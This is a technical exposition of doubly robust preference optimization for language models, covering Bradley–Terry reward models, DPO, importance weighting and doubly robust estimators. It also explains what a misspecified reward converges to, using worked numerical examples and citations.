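# Doubly robust preference optimization when the Bradley–Terry reward model is misspecified

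## Preference data, reward models and direct preference optimization

Doubly robust preference optimization tunes a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. It combines a model that predicts which response a rater will prefer with weights that correct for how the responses got into the data. Its appeal is a guarantee borrowed from statistics that, as the data grow without limit, the method gives the right answer if either the preference model or the weights are correct. Most preference tuning lacks this protection and relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward and that the difference between two rewards determines the chance that one response beats the other. Real preferences may not fit this model, and when they don't, it is not obvious what counts as the right answer.

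Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, which yields the "SFT model"), and finally tune it on comparisons between answers, partly because people find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one. Researchers call the language model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x.

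### One record, and the function behind it

A record of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response the rater preferred. The prompt might be a long Reddit post and the responses two attempts at summarizing it. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) write the record as (X, Y₁, Y₂, Z), where Z is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise. They use the standard set-up, in which a model produces two responses independently and a human expert picks one. Their algorithm is called doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO).

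Labels usually cost much more than responses. A common routine is to generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or every pair (four responses make six pairs). To improve on this, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating a larger pool of responses and sending only the most informative pairs to raters. This changes which pairs appear in the data and how often, but not the raters' preferences.

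The preference function g*(x, y, y′) is the true probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ for a prompt x. Swapping the responses gives the complement, g*(x, y′, y) = 1 − g*(x, y, y′). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) attributes the randomness to the choice of rater. Under that interpretation, a value of 0.73 means that 73% of people prefer y, though some of the rest may firmly disagree. If another language model supplies the labels, as now often happens, g* describes that model's preferences instead. Any estimate of g* is a preference model, written ĝ.

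### The Bradley–Terry model

In general g* can assign almost any probability to any pair. The Bradley–Terry model cuts this freedom down by assuming a reward r(x, y) for each single response, with

g*(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to every reward for a given prompt leaves them unchanged, and no number of comparisons can recover the absolute level of the rewards.

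The restriction starts to matter with three responses. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under the model, each of these win rates corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2, which implies that A beats C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time in the population, g* is still well defined, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits it.

The link function is the increasing function that turns a reward gap into a probability. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function, but other choices are possible. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the hidden reward but treats the link function as unknown, which assumes less than Bradley–Terry but more than allowing any g*.

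### Fitting a reward, then maximizing it

The older way of using the records has two stages, and together they make up the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first, developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training minimizes, over all records, the average of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A record contributes a loss of 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that when g* has the Bradley–Terry form, the fitted probabilities converge to g* as the dataset grows.

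The second stage trains the policy to produce responses with high fitted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model. With α for that fixed model, the objective is

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π, minus β × KL(π ‖ α).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / α(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) explicitly notes that it also discourages drift that would exploit errors in the reward. The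 usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

The number β sets the trade-off between reward and closeness to α, and small values allow large departures from α. Suppose α produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that raters prefer the better one 73% of the time. At β = 1, the best policy favours the better response by odds of e to 1, or 73% to 27%. At β = 0.1, the odds are e^10 to 1, about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost never produces the other response, even though raters prefer it 27% of the time.

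### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the two-stage objective in four lines:

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is π(y | x) = α(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
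2. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/α(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Subtracting the same expression for y′ removes Z(x), which depends on the prompt alone: r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log(π(y | x)/α(y | x)) − β log(π(y′ | x)/α(y′ | x)).
4. Putting this difference into the reward-model loss leaves a loss in which the policy is the only unknown.

The first line holds because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to the policy in that line, and this divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are equal. The third line matters most in practice because Z(x) cancels, which avoids having to compute it by summing over every possible response.

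After the substitution, β times the log-ratio of the trained policy to α serves as the reward. DPO training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the most weight on records that this implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. DPO computes the policy differently from the two-stage method, but it still fits a Bradley–Terry model and so makes the same assumption about people's preferences. If that model fits the preferences perfectly and the two-stage method finds the optimal reward, both methods have the same optimal policy.

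The DPO loss contains α explicitly but not the probabilities with which the responses entered the dataset, so a developer can run DPO on pairs of any origin. The same is true of training reward models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that uses the same derivation, notes that the reward loss needs only labelled pairs, whoever generated them, though pairs from models close to the intended policy make the learned reward more reliable where it will be used.

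### Three jobs for one "reference policy"

The literature mostly calls α the reference policy, but it also uses that term for two other things. Doubly robust methods require distinguishing the three.

The *sampling policy* is the distribution that the compared responses came from. The *anchor policy*, α in the formulas above, is the model that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to. The *opponent policy* is the model that the trained policy is compared against to measure how often it wins. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines a model's win rate as the probability that a rater prefers its response to the opponent's. This is the average of g*(x, y, y′) over prompts x, responses y from the trained policy and responses y′ from the opponent policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this quantity total preference.

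Theory papers tend to give several or all of these roles to one model. In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a single reference policy draws both responses, anchors the penalty and serves as the opponent, which is convenient because every response in the dataset is then also a sample from the opponent. Han and colleagues use one policy to sample responses and anchor the penalty, and they need no opponent because they measure success by reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues come closer to separating the roles. They use one policy to sample the data and serve as the opponent, and the anchor may be a different policy. Kallus allows the pairs to come from a distribution other than the anchor, provided that this distribution gives enough probability to the pairs the anchor would produce.

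In practice, the anchor is normally the SFT model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). If that model also generated the responses, the sampling policy and the anchor policy coincide. But developers often reuse public datasets. When the original SFT model was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute on the preferred responses and used it as the anchor, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the responses may come from a model other than the one being trained, or from a mixture of models.

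*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes preference data drawn from two sampling policies, neither of which was the anchor. For the reasoning version of the model, the developers took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B, a comparatively strong model from another developer, and each rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. They then used DPO to train their own SFT model, which by the usual convention is also the anchor. The size of the model that wrote each response determined its label, and no rater compared the pair. It is hard to say what g* means for such records. The recipe builds on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that the gap in quality between the two responses strongly predicts how much DPO helps, and that DPO can help even when the chosen responses come from models no stronger than the one in training.

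On AlpacaEval 2, a commonly used benchmark of open-ended instructions, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate from 69.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 78.6%. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) explains that another model, GPT-4 Turbo, is both the benchmark's standard opponent and its default judge.

The choice of opponent can affect how win rates rank models, so a win rate is incomplete unless the opponent is named. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models as the fixed opponent on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with a ranking from all pairings. (They call the opponent the "anchor", which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) With one AI judge, the rank correlation ranged from 0.957 for a middling opponent down to 0.818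 for OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not separate the others.

### Consistency, and consistency for what

Doubly robust methods offer a guarantee of consistency. An estimator is consistent for a target if the probability of missing the target by more than a given margin, however small, goes to zero as the number of records grows. This property concerns only the limit, so a consistent estimator can still be badly off on a real dataset.

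A Bradley–Terry fit typically converges to some reward function as data accumulate, whether or not the model is correct, so consistency has to be defined relative to a specific target. Preference tuning has three candidate targets.

One target is the reward function, which can be determined from comparisons only up to a shift per prompt. This target presupposes that a true reward exists. Another target is the win rate of a given policy against a given opponent, which is an average of g* and exists for any preferences.

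The last candidate is the best policy, but authors define "best" differently. Kallus aims for the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence from the anchor. Xu and colleagues aim for the highest win rate against one opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines the best policy as one that no other policy beats more than half the time, which removes the dependence on a chosen opponent.

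Munos and colleagues warn that maximizing reward may conflict with maximizing win rate even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Xu and colleagues observe that, under the model, the two lead to the same policy. This is true if the policy is free to give the highest-reward response to every prompt, but it can fail when the set of policies is limited. Suppose every response from the opponent has reward 0. A steady policy whose responses all have reward 1 wins 73% of the time. An erratic policy, with reward 5 on half its responses and −1 on the other half, has twice the average reward but wins only 63% of the time, because the logistic curve flattens out and a large margin still counts as one win. If these are the only two policies available, a method that is consistent for the reward-maximizing policy will pick the erratic one, and a method that is consistent for the highest win rate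 will pick the steady one.

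## Double robustness when each response has its own score

Doubly robust estimation is decades older than preference tuning, and it is easiest to follow when each response has its own numerical score, such as a star rating. Suppose a developer has a log of prompts, each with one response from the sampling policy and a score for that response. The developer wants to know the average score that a different policy, the target policy, would receive. The log over-represents responses that the sampling policy favours and has no scores for responses that policy did not produce.

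Statisticians first encountered this as a missing-data problem. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) traces the solution to Cassel, Särndal and Wretman, who proposed it for sample surveys in 1976, and to Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, who independently found a more general version in 1994. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to contextual bandits, problems such as ad placement in which a system sees a user, picks one item and observes the reaction to that item only. Answering a prompt and receiving a score for the answer, as a language model does, is also a contextual bandit problem.

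### Three estimates of one average

The propensity μ(y | x) is the probability that the sampling policy gives response y to prompt x, and π(y | x) is the same probability under the target policy. The true average score of that response is s*(x, y). The target policy's value V is the average of s*(x, y) over prompts x, with responses y drawn from π.

In an example with one prompt and two possible responses, a and b, the sampling policy produces a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. Their true scores are 0.5 and 0.9. The target policy reverses the probabilities, so its value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The plain average of the logged scores converges to 0.58, the value of the sampling policy.

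The *direct method* fits an outcome model ŝ(x, y) that predicts the score, then averages the predictions over the target policy's responses. If a crude model predicts 0.6 for both responses, the estimate is 0.60.

*Importance weighting* needs no outcome model. It multiplies each logged score by π(y | x) / μ̂(y | x), where μ̂ is the developer's estimate of the propensity, and averages the results. If the estimates are correct, the weights are 0.25 for a and 4 for b, and the average converges to 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the developer wrongly estimates both propensities as 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and the average converges to 0.448.

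The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the direct method and uses the weights only to correct it. For each record (x, y, s) it computes

Σ π(y′ | x) ŝ(x, y′) + [π(y | x) / μ̂(y | x)] × (s − ŝ(x, y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y′, and then averages over the records. The crude model leaves residuals of −0.1 on a and 0.3 on b. With the right propensities, the weighted residuals average 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.22, exactly what the direct method was missing. With the wrong propensities they average only 0.064, and the estimate stops at 0.664.

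| Propensities | Imputed scores | Direct method | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| right | wrong | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| wrong | right | 0.82 | 0.448 | 0.82 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.60 | 0.448 | 0.664 |

### Why one correct part is enough

For a fixed prompt, the log contains response y with probability μ(y), so the expected value of the doubly robust estimator is

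Σ π(y) ŝ(y) + Σ μ(y) [π(y) / μ̂(y)] (s*(y) − ŝ(y)).

If the propensities are correct, μ cancels μ̂ and the correction becomes Σ π(y) (s*(y) − ŝ(y)). Adding this to the direct part removes ŝ and leaves V. If the outcome model is correct, the residuals average zero for every response, whatever the weights, and the direct part equals V. In both cases, the average over records converges to V as the number of records grows.

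Subtracting V from the expected value gives the bias when neither part is right:

bias = Σ π(y) × (1 − μ(y)/μ̂(y)) × (ŝ(y) − s*(y)).

Each response's contribution to the error left in the limit is the relative error in its propensity times the error in its score. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) derived this formula in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* and showed that the total error is at most the largest relative propensity error times the average score error. In the example, both propensities have a relative error of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the imputed scores are off by 0.26 on average under the target policy. The product is 0.156, which is the gap between 0.82 and 0.664.

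The formula also gives zero bias if, for each response to each prompt, at least one of the propensity and the outcome model is right, even if neither is right everywhere. For example, a developer might know the exact propensities for one portion of a log and have a good outcome model for the rest.

### What the guarantee assumes

The sampling policy must be able to produce every response that the target policy can produce, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the sampling policy never generated b, reweighting could not make up for the missing records, and an outcome model could only guess b's score by extrapolating from a. In practice, very small propensities cause nearly as much trouble as zeros, because a few records then get very large weights.

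Selection must also not depend on the unseen score, once the prompt and the response are given. Suppose that raters who dislike b tend to skip it instead of scoring it. The remaining scores for b are then too high. An outcome model trained on them inherits the inflation, and weights that depend only on the prompt and response cannot undo it, so both parts fail together. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that a sampling policy's probabilities are mathematically the same thing as the treatment-assignment probabilities of causal inference, but that the shared mathematics does not supply the assumptions a causal reading needs. (With pairs, the corresponding danger is selection that depends on the preference label.)

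The developer should fit the outcome model and any estimated propensities on different records from those that enter the average. An outcome model flexible enough to memorize its training scores leaves residuals of zero on those records, so the correction vanishes and the estimate equals the direct method's. Cross-fitting avoids this and still uses every record. The developer splits the records into folds, fits the auxiliary models on all folds but one, applies them to the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. Dudík and colleagues assumed such a separation in their theory, but in their experiments on choosing policies they fitted the outcome model on the same training data because they expected the dependence to be weak.

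### Permanent errors and shrinking errors

A doubly robust estimator converges to the right answer even if one of its two models stays wrong however large the dataset. Statisticians also value it because small errors in both models barely affect it. *Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a tutorial for epidemiologists, calls the first property "doubly robust consistency" and the second "rate double robustness". The second requires both models to converge to the truth, and the error they cause then shrinks at the product of their two rates.

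If both errors in the example shrink to a tenth of their size, the estimated propensities become 0.77 and 0.23 and the imputed scores become 0.51 and 0.87. The direct method's error then falls from 0.22 to 0.022, while the doubly robust error falls from 0.156 to 0.003. If only the propensities improve and the model keeps imputing 0.6, the doubly robust error is 0.032, ten times as large. The doubly robust estimator stays consistent even when the outcome model is permanently wrong, but its error then shrinks only as fast as the error in the propensities.

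This insensitivity is called Neyman orthogonality. A small change in the auxiliary models, starting from the truth, has no first-order effect on the average that defines the estimate. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, show that the doubly robust estimator has this property and plain weighting does not, and they advise against combining plain weighting with generic machine learning. A commonly cited benchmark is that both models' errors should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. The product of the errors then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error, and standard confidence intervals remain valid. *Doubly Robust Estimation under Covariate-Induced Dependent Left Truncation* (2022) adds that one model may converge arbitrarily slowly if the other converges fast enough to keep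 the product small.

Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method reaches this benchmark for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure, and that guarantees for particular learners often do not cover off-the-shelf settings. A score that depends on the whole text of a response is a very high-dimensional function.

A doubly robust estimator is always orthogonal. Starting from the truth, changing only the propensities leaves its limit unchanged, and so does changing only the outcome model. The first-order effect of changing both is the sum of these two effects, which is zero. *Minimax Kernel Machine Learning for a Class of Doubly Robust Functionals* (2021) points out that an orthogonal estimator need not be doubly robust. For example, if an estimator's bias is the square of one model's error, small errors hardly affect it, but no other model can remove the bias if that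 error persists.

The doubly robust estimator is efficient if both of its models are correct, meaning that it has the lowest large-sample variance achievable without assuming a particular form for the scores. Kang and Schafer stress that this efficiency is not guaranteed when either model is wrong.

Even a wrong outcome model can reduce variance, though. With the right propensities and no noise in the scores, plain weighting has a standard error of 0.14 on 100 records from the example, because the estimate depends heavily on how often b appears. The doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.05, even with 0.6 imputed for both responses, because its weights multiply small residuals instead of whole scores. Dudík and colleagues saw the same benefit on nine public classification datasets, where they hid the outcome of every action except one picked at random. They knew the propensities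 exactly, so weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The direct method had a large bias because its linear model fitted poorly.

### When both parts are somewhat wrong

In practice, neither part is likely to be exactly right. In the example, the doubly robust estimate was still more accurate than both alternatives when both parts were wrong, but a different error can make it less accurate than the direct method. If the developer believes b has a propensity of 0.05 when it is really 0.2, the weight on b becomes 16 and the doubly robust estimate converges to 1.54, even though no response scores above 0.9. The direct method gives 0.60, which is much closer to the true value of 0.82.

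Kang and Schafer simulated this kind of failure by estimating a population mean of 210 when about half of the outcomes were missing. They generated the data from four variables but gave the analyst only distorted versions of them. The resulting models were wrong but appeared to fit well. In one sample the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and the predictions of both wrong models correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct ones. The table gives the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 units each.

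| Correct part | Regression (direct method) | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| propensities only | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| outcome model only | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
| neither | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The guarantee held whenever one part was correct. With neither correct, the doubly robust error was about 90 times that of simple regression, and it was larger with 1,000 units than with 200, where it was 12.96. A few samples with very large weights caused most of this error. But the median absolute error, which such samples barely affect, was still lower for regression, at 1.15 against 5.32. Other doubly robust estimators did better, including one that rescales the weights, but none that Kang and Schafer tried improved on simple regression.

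It is one artificial example, and the authors concede that a good analyst would never use simple weighting with weights that extreme. The usual remedy is to cap the weights, as Xu and colleagues do in DRPO. But a capped weight is deliberately wrong, so the estimator again relies on the outcome model. If the imputed scores are wrong, capping the weight on b at 2 instead of 4 moves the doubly robust estimate in the example from 0.82 to 0.70.

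Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, compared the estimators' large-sample biases and derived conditions under which the doubly robust estimator is less biased than weighting. Roughly, the propensity errors must shift the weighted average of the imputed scores in the same direction as that of the true scores, and by less than twice as much. A bad enough outcome model violates this condition. With propensities of 0.5 and imputed scores of 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, which reverse the true order, the doubly robust estimate is 0.388, worse than the 0.448 from weighting alone.

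In Waernbaum and Pazzagli's simulations, where the propensities stayed away from 0 and 1, the doubly robust estimator had the smallest limiting bias in two of the three designs, and weighting with rescaled weights had the smallest in the third. These results are much less unfavorable to the doubly robust estimator than Kang and Schafer's, and the absence of tiny propensities probably explains much of the difference. Waernbaum and Pazzagli conclude that the doubly robust estimator may often have less bias than weighting, but is not guaranteed to.

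### The first use with language models

In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) proposed what was, to their knowledge, the first doubly robust method for tuning language models. Their data consisted of single texts, each with a numerical outcome from a reader. They trained the model to maximize an estimate of the average outcome its texts would receive. Causal preference optimization (CPO) estimates this average by importance weighting, and DR-CPO uses a doubly robust estimator. They proved that the DR-CPO estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the outcome model is correct.

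They also argued that standard tuning, which uses reinforcement learning against a reward model, is a form of the direct method, because the reward model supplies every score and no weighted residuals correct it.

The direct part of DR-CPO needs predictions for texts from the model being trained, which changes at every step. Lin and colleagues therefore drew texts from a fixed language model and reweighted them. These texts need no human scores, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows. Lin and colleagues show that DR-CPO has lower variance than CPO when these extra texts greatly outnumber the scored ones and the outcome model predicts better than a constant.

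Lin and colleagues preferred crowdsourced data because the platform assigns texts to readers at random. The propensities are therefore known, which meets one of the two alternative conditions for double robustness by design. Known propensities don't ensure overlap, however. If each of n texts in a collection has propensity 1/n, every text outside the collection has propensity zero, yet a language model gives some probability to almost any text. They thought this lack of overlap was unlikely to matter in practice. In their experiments they also replaced the known propensities with estimates from a fine-tuned language model, which worked better but were no longer certain to be right.

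They tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare the outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. On social media comments that raters had marked as hateful or not, DR-CPO produced the less hateful text in 56.0% of comparisons with the direct method and 52.4% of comparisons with a model that had only been fine-tuned. Its 51.8% win rate against CPO was within the margin of error.

The other dataset contained short arguments about the Hong Kong protests, which readers had rated from 0 to 100 by how much the United States should support Hong Kong. DR-CPO won only 44.1% of comparisons with CPO and 47.7% with the fine-tuned model. The outcome model was a linear regression on word categories, and Lin and colleagues suspect that it added more noise than information. This fits the theory, in which a poor outcome model leaves the estimator consistent but can raise its variance.

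To test robustness, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome model on Hong Kong ratings with the sign reversed, while the weighted part kept the real ratings. This hurt the direct method, whose version with the correct ratings won 54.6% of comparisons with the corrupted version. For DR-CPO, the corrupted version won 54.4% of comparisons with the correct one. The guarantee implies no harm in the limit but doesn't explain an improvement, and Lin and colleagues don't explain it either. The comparison used 600 pairs and a noisy measure. In the paper's check on the Hong Kong texts, human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well.

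Lin and colleagues left paired data for future work. Xu and colleagues studied that case, and they cite the paper by Lin and colleagues as the only earlier application of doubly robust methods to tuning language models.

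## What a misspecified Bradley–Terry reward converges to

For pairwise preference data, the usual outcome model is a Bradley–Terry reward. If no such reward fits the raters' preferences, the fitted reward typically converges, as records accumulate, to the best available approximation, which statisticians call the pseudo-true reward. Unlike doubly robust methods, ordinary reward-model training and DPO have no weights that could correct a misspecified reward, so their results depend entirely on which approximation they converge to.

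### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Suppose raters prefer y to y′ with true probability p = g*(x, y, y′), and a reward r gives the modelled probability q = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)). The expected training loss on this pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). This equals a constant that depends only on p, plus the KL divergence between the true and the modelled probability,

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

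Over a whole dataset, each pair counts in proportion to w(x, y, y′), the share of records in which raters compared y with y′ on prompt x. The pseudo-true reward is therefore the r that minimizes

Σ w(x, y, y′) × KL(g*(x, y, y′) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this without assuming anything about where the preferences come from. It describes training as a projection of the true preferences onto the set of Bradley–Terry models, with KL divergence as the distance.

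They also checked it on synthetic data with 16 items and a known reward. They built one set of preferences that follows this reward exactly and another that no reward fits but that has the same projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the trained networks were about equally close to the common target, with root mean squared errors of 0.10 and 0.07. Their predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

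### Collecting different pairs changes the limit

If some Bradley–Terry reward fits g* exactly, the weights don't matter because every term in the sum can be zero at once. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the weights determine the tradeoff.

In the earlier example, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The table shows what the Bradley–Terry reward converges to under different collection plans as the number of labels drawn directly from these probabilities grows.

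| Relative frequency of A–B, B–C and A–C | Reward gap between A and B | Modelled chance that A beats B | Modelled chance that A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 1.0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.46 | 61% | 72% |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | 0.24 | 56% | 62% |

Policy training magnifies the difference. At β = 0.1, with the same rater opinions in both cases, a reward gap of 1.0 multiplies the anchor policy's odds of A over B by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.24 multiplies them by about 11.

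The order of the responses can change too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of which order results when the two responses in each pair are independent draws from one sampling policy and the reward can take any value for each response. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero, which means that

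average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of g*(y, z), over responses z from the sampling policy.

The fitted reward reproduces each response's overall win rate against the sampling policy, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The predicted win rate increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate always has a higher reward. Social choice theorists call this win rate the Borda score.

This property is useful if the sampling policy is also the opponent policy, because the response with the highest pseudo-true reward then also has the highest win rate. It is less useful for other targets. In a counterexample from *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking policies by performance, one policy has a mean score of 0.85 and another scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The second wins about 70% of their comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit ranks it first despite its lower mean. More data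 reduces the uncertainty of the fit but doesn't correct the ranking.

A Borda score also depends on which responses the sampling policy produces. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses, D, E and F, and two equally large groups of raters. One group assigns them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4. Across both groups, E beats D 50.2% of the time, D beats F 57.5% of the time and E beats F 52.0% of the time. If F makes up 2% of the sampled responses and D and E split the rest equally, DPO ranks E above D. If F makes up 4%, DPO ranks D above E, because D beats F more often than E does. A developer could cause such a reversal by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, each of which counts as a separate candidate.

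Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the four answers separately by political leaning. A moderate shift in how often each answer served as the alternative (a total variation distance of 0.2 from equal shares) changed which answer had the highest Borda score.

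When the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs matters much less. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the true reward then minimizes the DPO loss under any sampling distribution. But the loss does not constrain the policy's relative probabilities for responses that never appear in the data.

The closest Bradley–Terry model can also be defined by least squares instead of the KL projection. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) fits rewards to the log-odds of all pairs this way, with equal weight on every pair. In the A, B, C example, this gives a gap of 0.47 between A and B, regardless of which pairs the raters saw most often. This target differs from the KL projection, and very lopsided pairs influence it more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contains an example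 with four responses where two have favourable average log-odds against the other two, mostly because one pair splits 98% to 2%, but the KL projection gives the first two the lower average reward.

### How the model can fail

A prompt with n possible responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but a Bradley–Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). For ten responses, nine parameters have to fit 45 probabilities.

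Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate distributions, the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the two distributions. In the Olmo 3 data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a small model wrote every rejected one. If those draws were independent given the prompt, the reward is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, which may or may not resemble what people want. The result doesn't apply when the draws are dependent, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

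Even when each response has a single reward, the link function can be wrong, meaning that the logistic curve doesn't correctly turn reward gaps into probabilities. Thurstone's model, an older alternative that *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) mentions, uses the cumulative normal distribution. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, Thurstone's model implies that A beats B 84.1% of the time and beats C 97.7% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model with equal gaps that matches the 84.1% would predict that A beats C 96.6% of the time. The error is small here, but it can be much larger for other links.

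Pooled preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when every rater follows it. Suppose half the raters assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent among all three. The first half prefer A to B 88% of the time and A to C 98% of the time. Across all raters, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the first two rates would imply that A beats C 83% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the pseudo-true reward gives 65% for A over B, which is too low, and 78% for A over C, which is too high.

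This example also has a wrong link, because the pooled probability is ¼ + ½σ(reward gap), an increasing function of a single gap. When groups disagree about the order, changing the link may not help. In the D, E, F example, E narrowly beats D, so any single reward must rank E above D. E must then beat F at least as often as D does, but E beats F only 52.0% of the time, while D beats F 57.5% of the time.

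The fit also favours compromise responses. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, one third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, because it wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others. A developer who wants the average reward over raters can't recover it by collecting more anonymous labels. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that one comparison per user isn't enough to determine this average. It also notes that the 240,000 votes in a public chatbot dataset came from 90,000 users, who cast fewer than three votes each on average.

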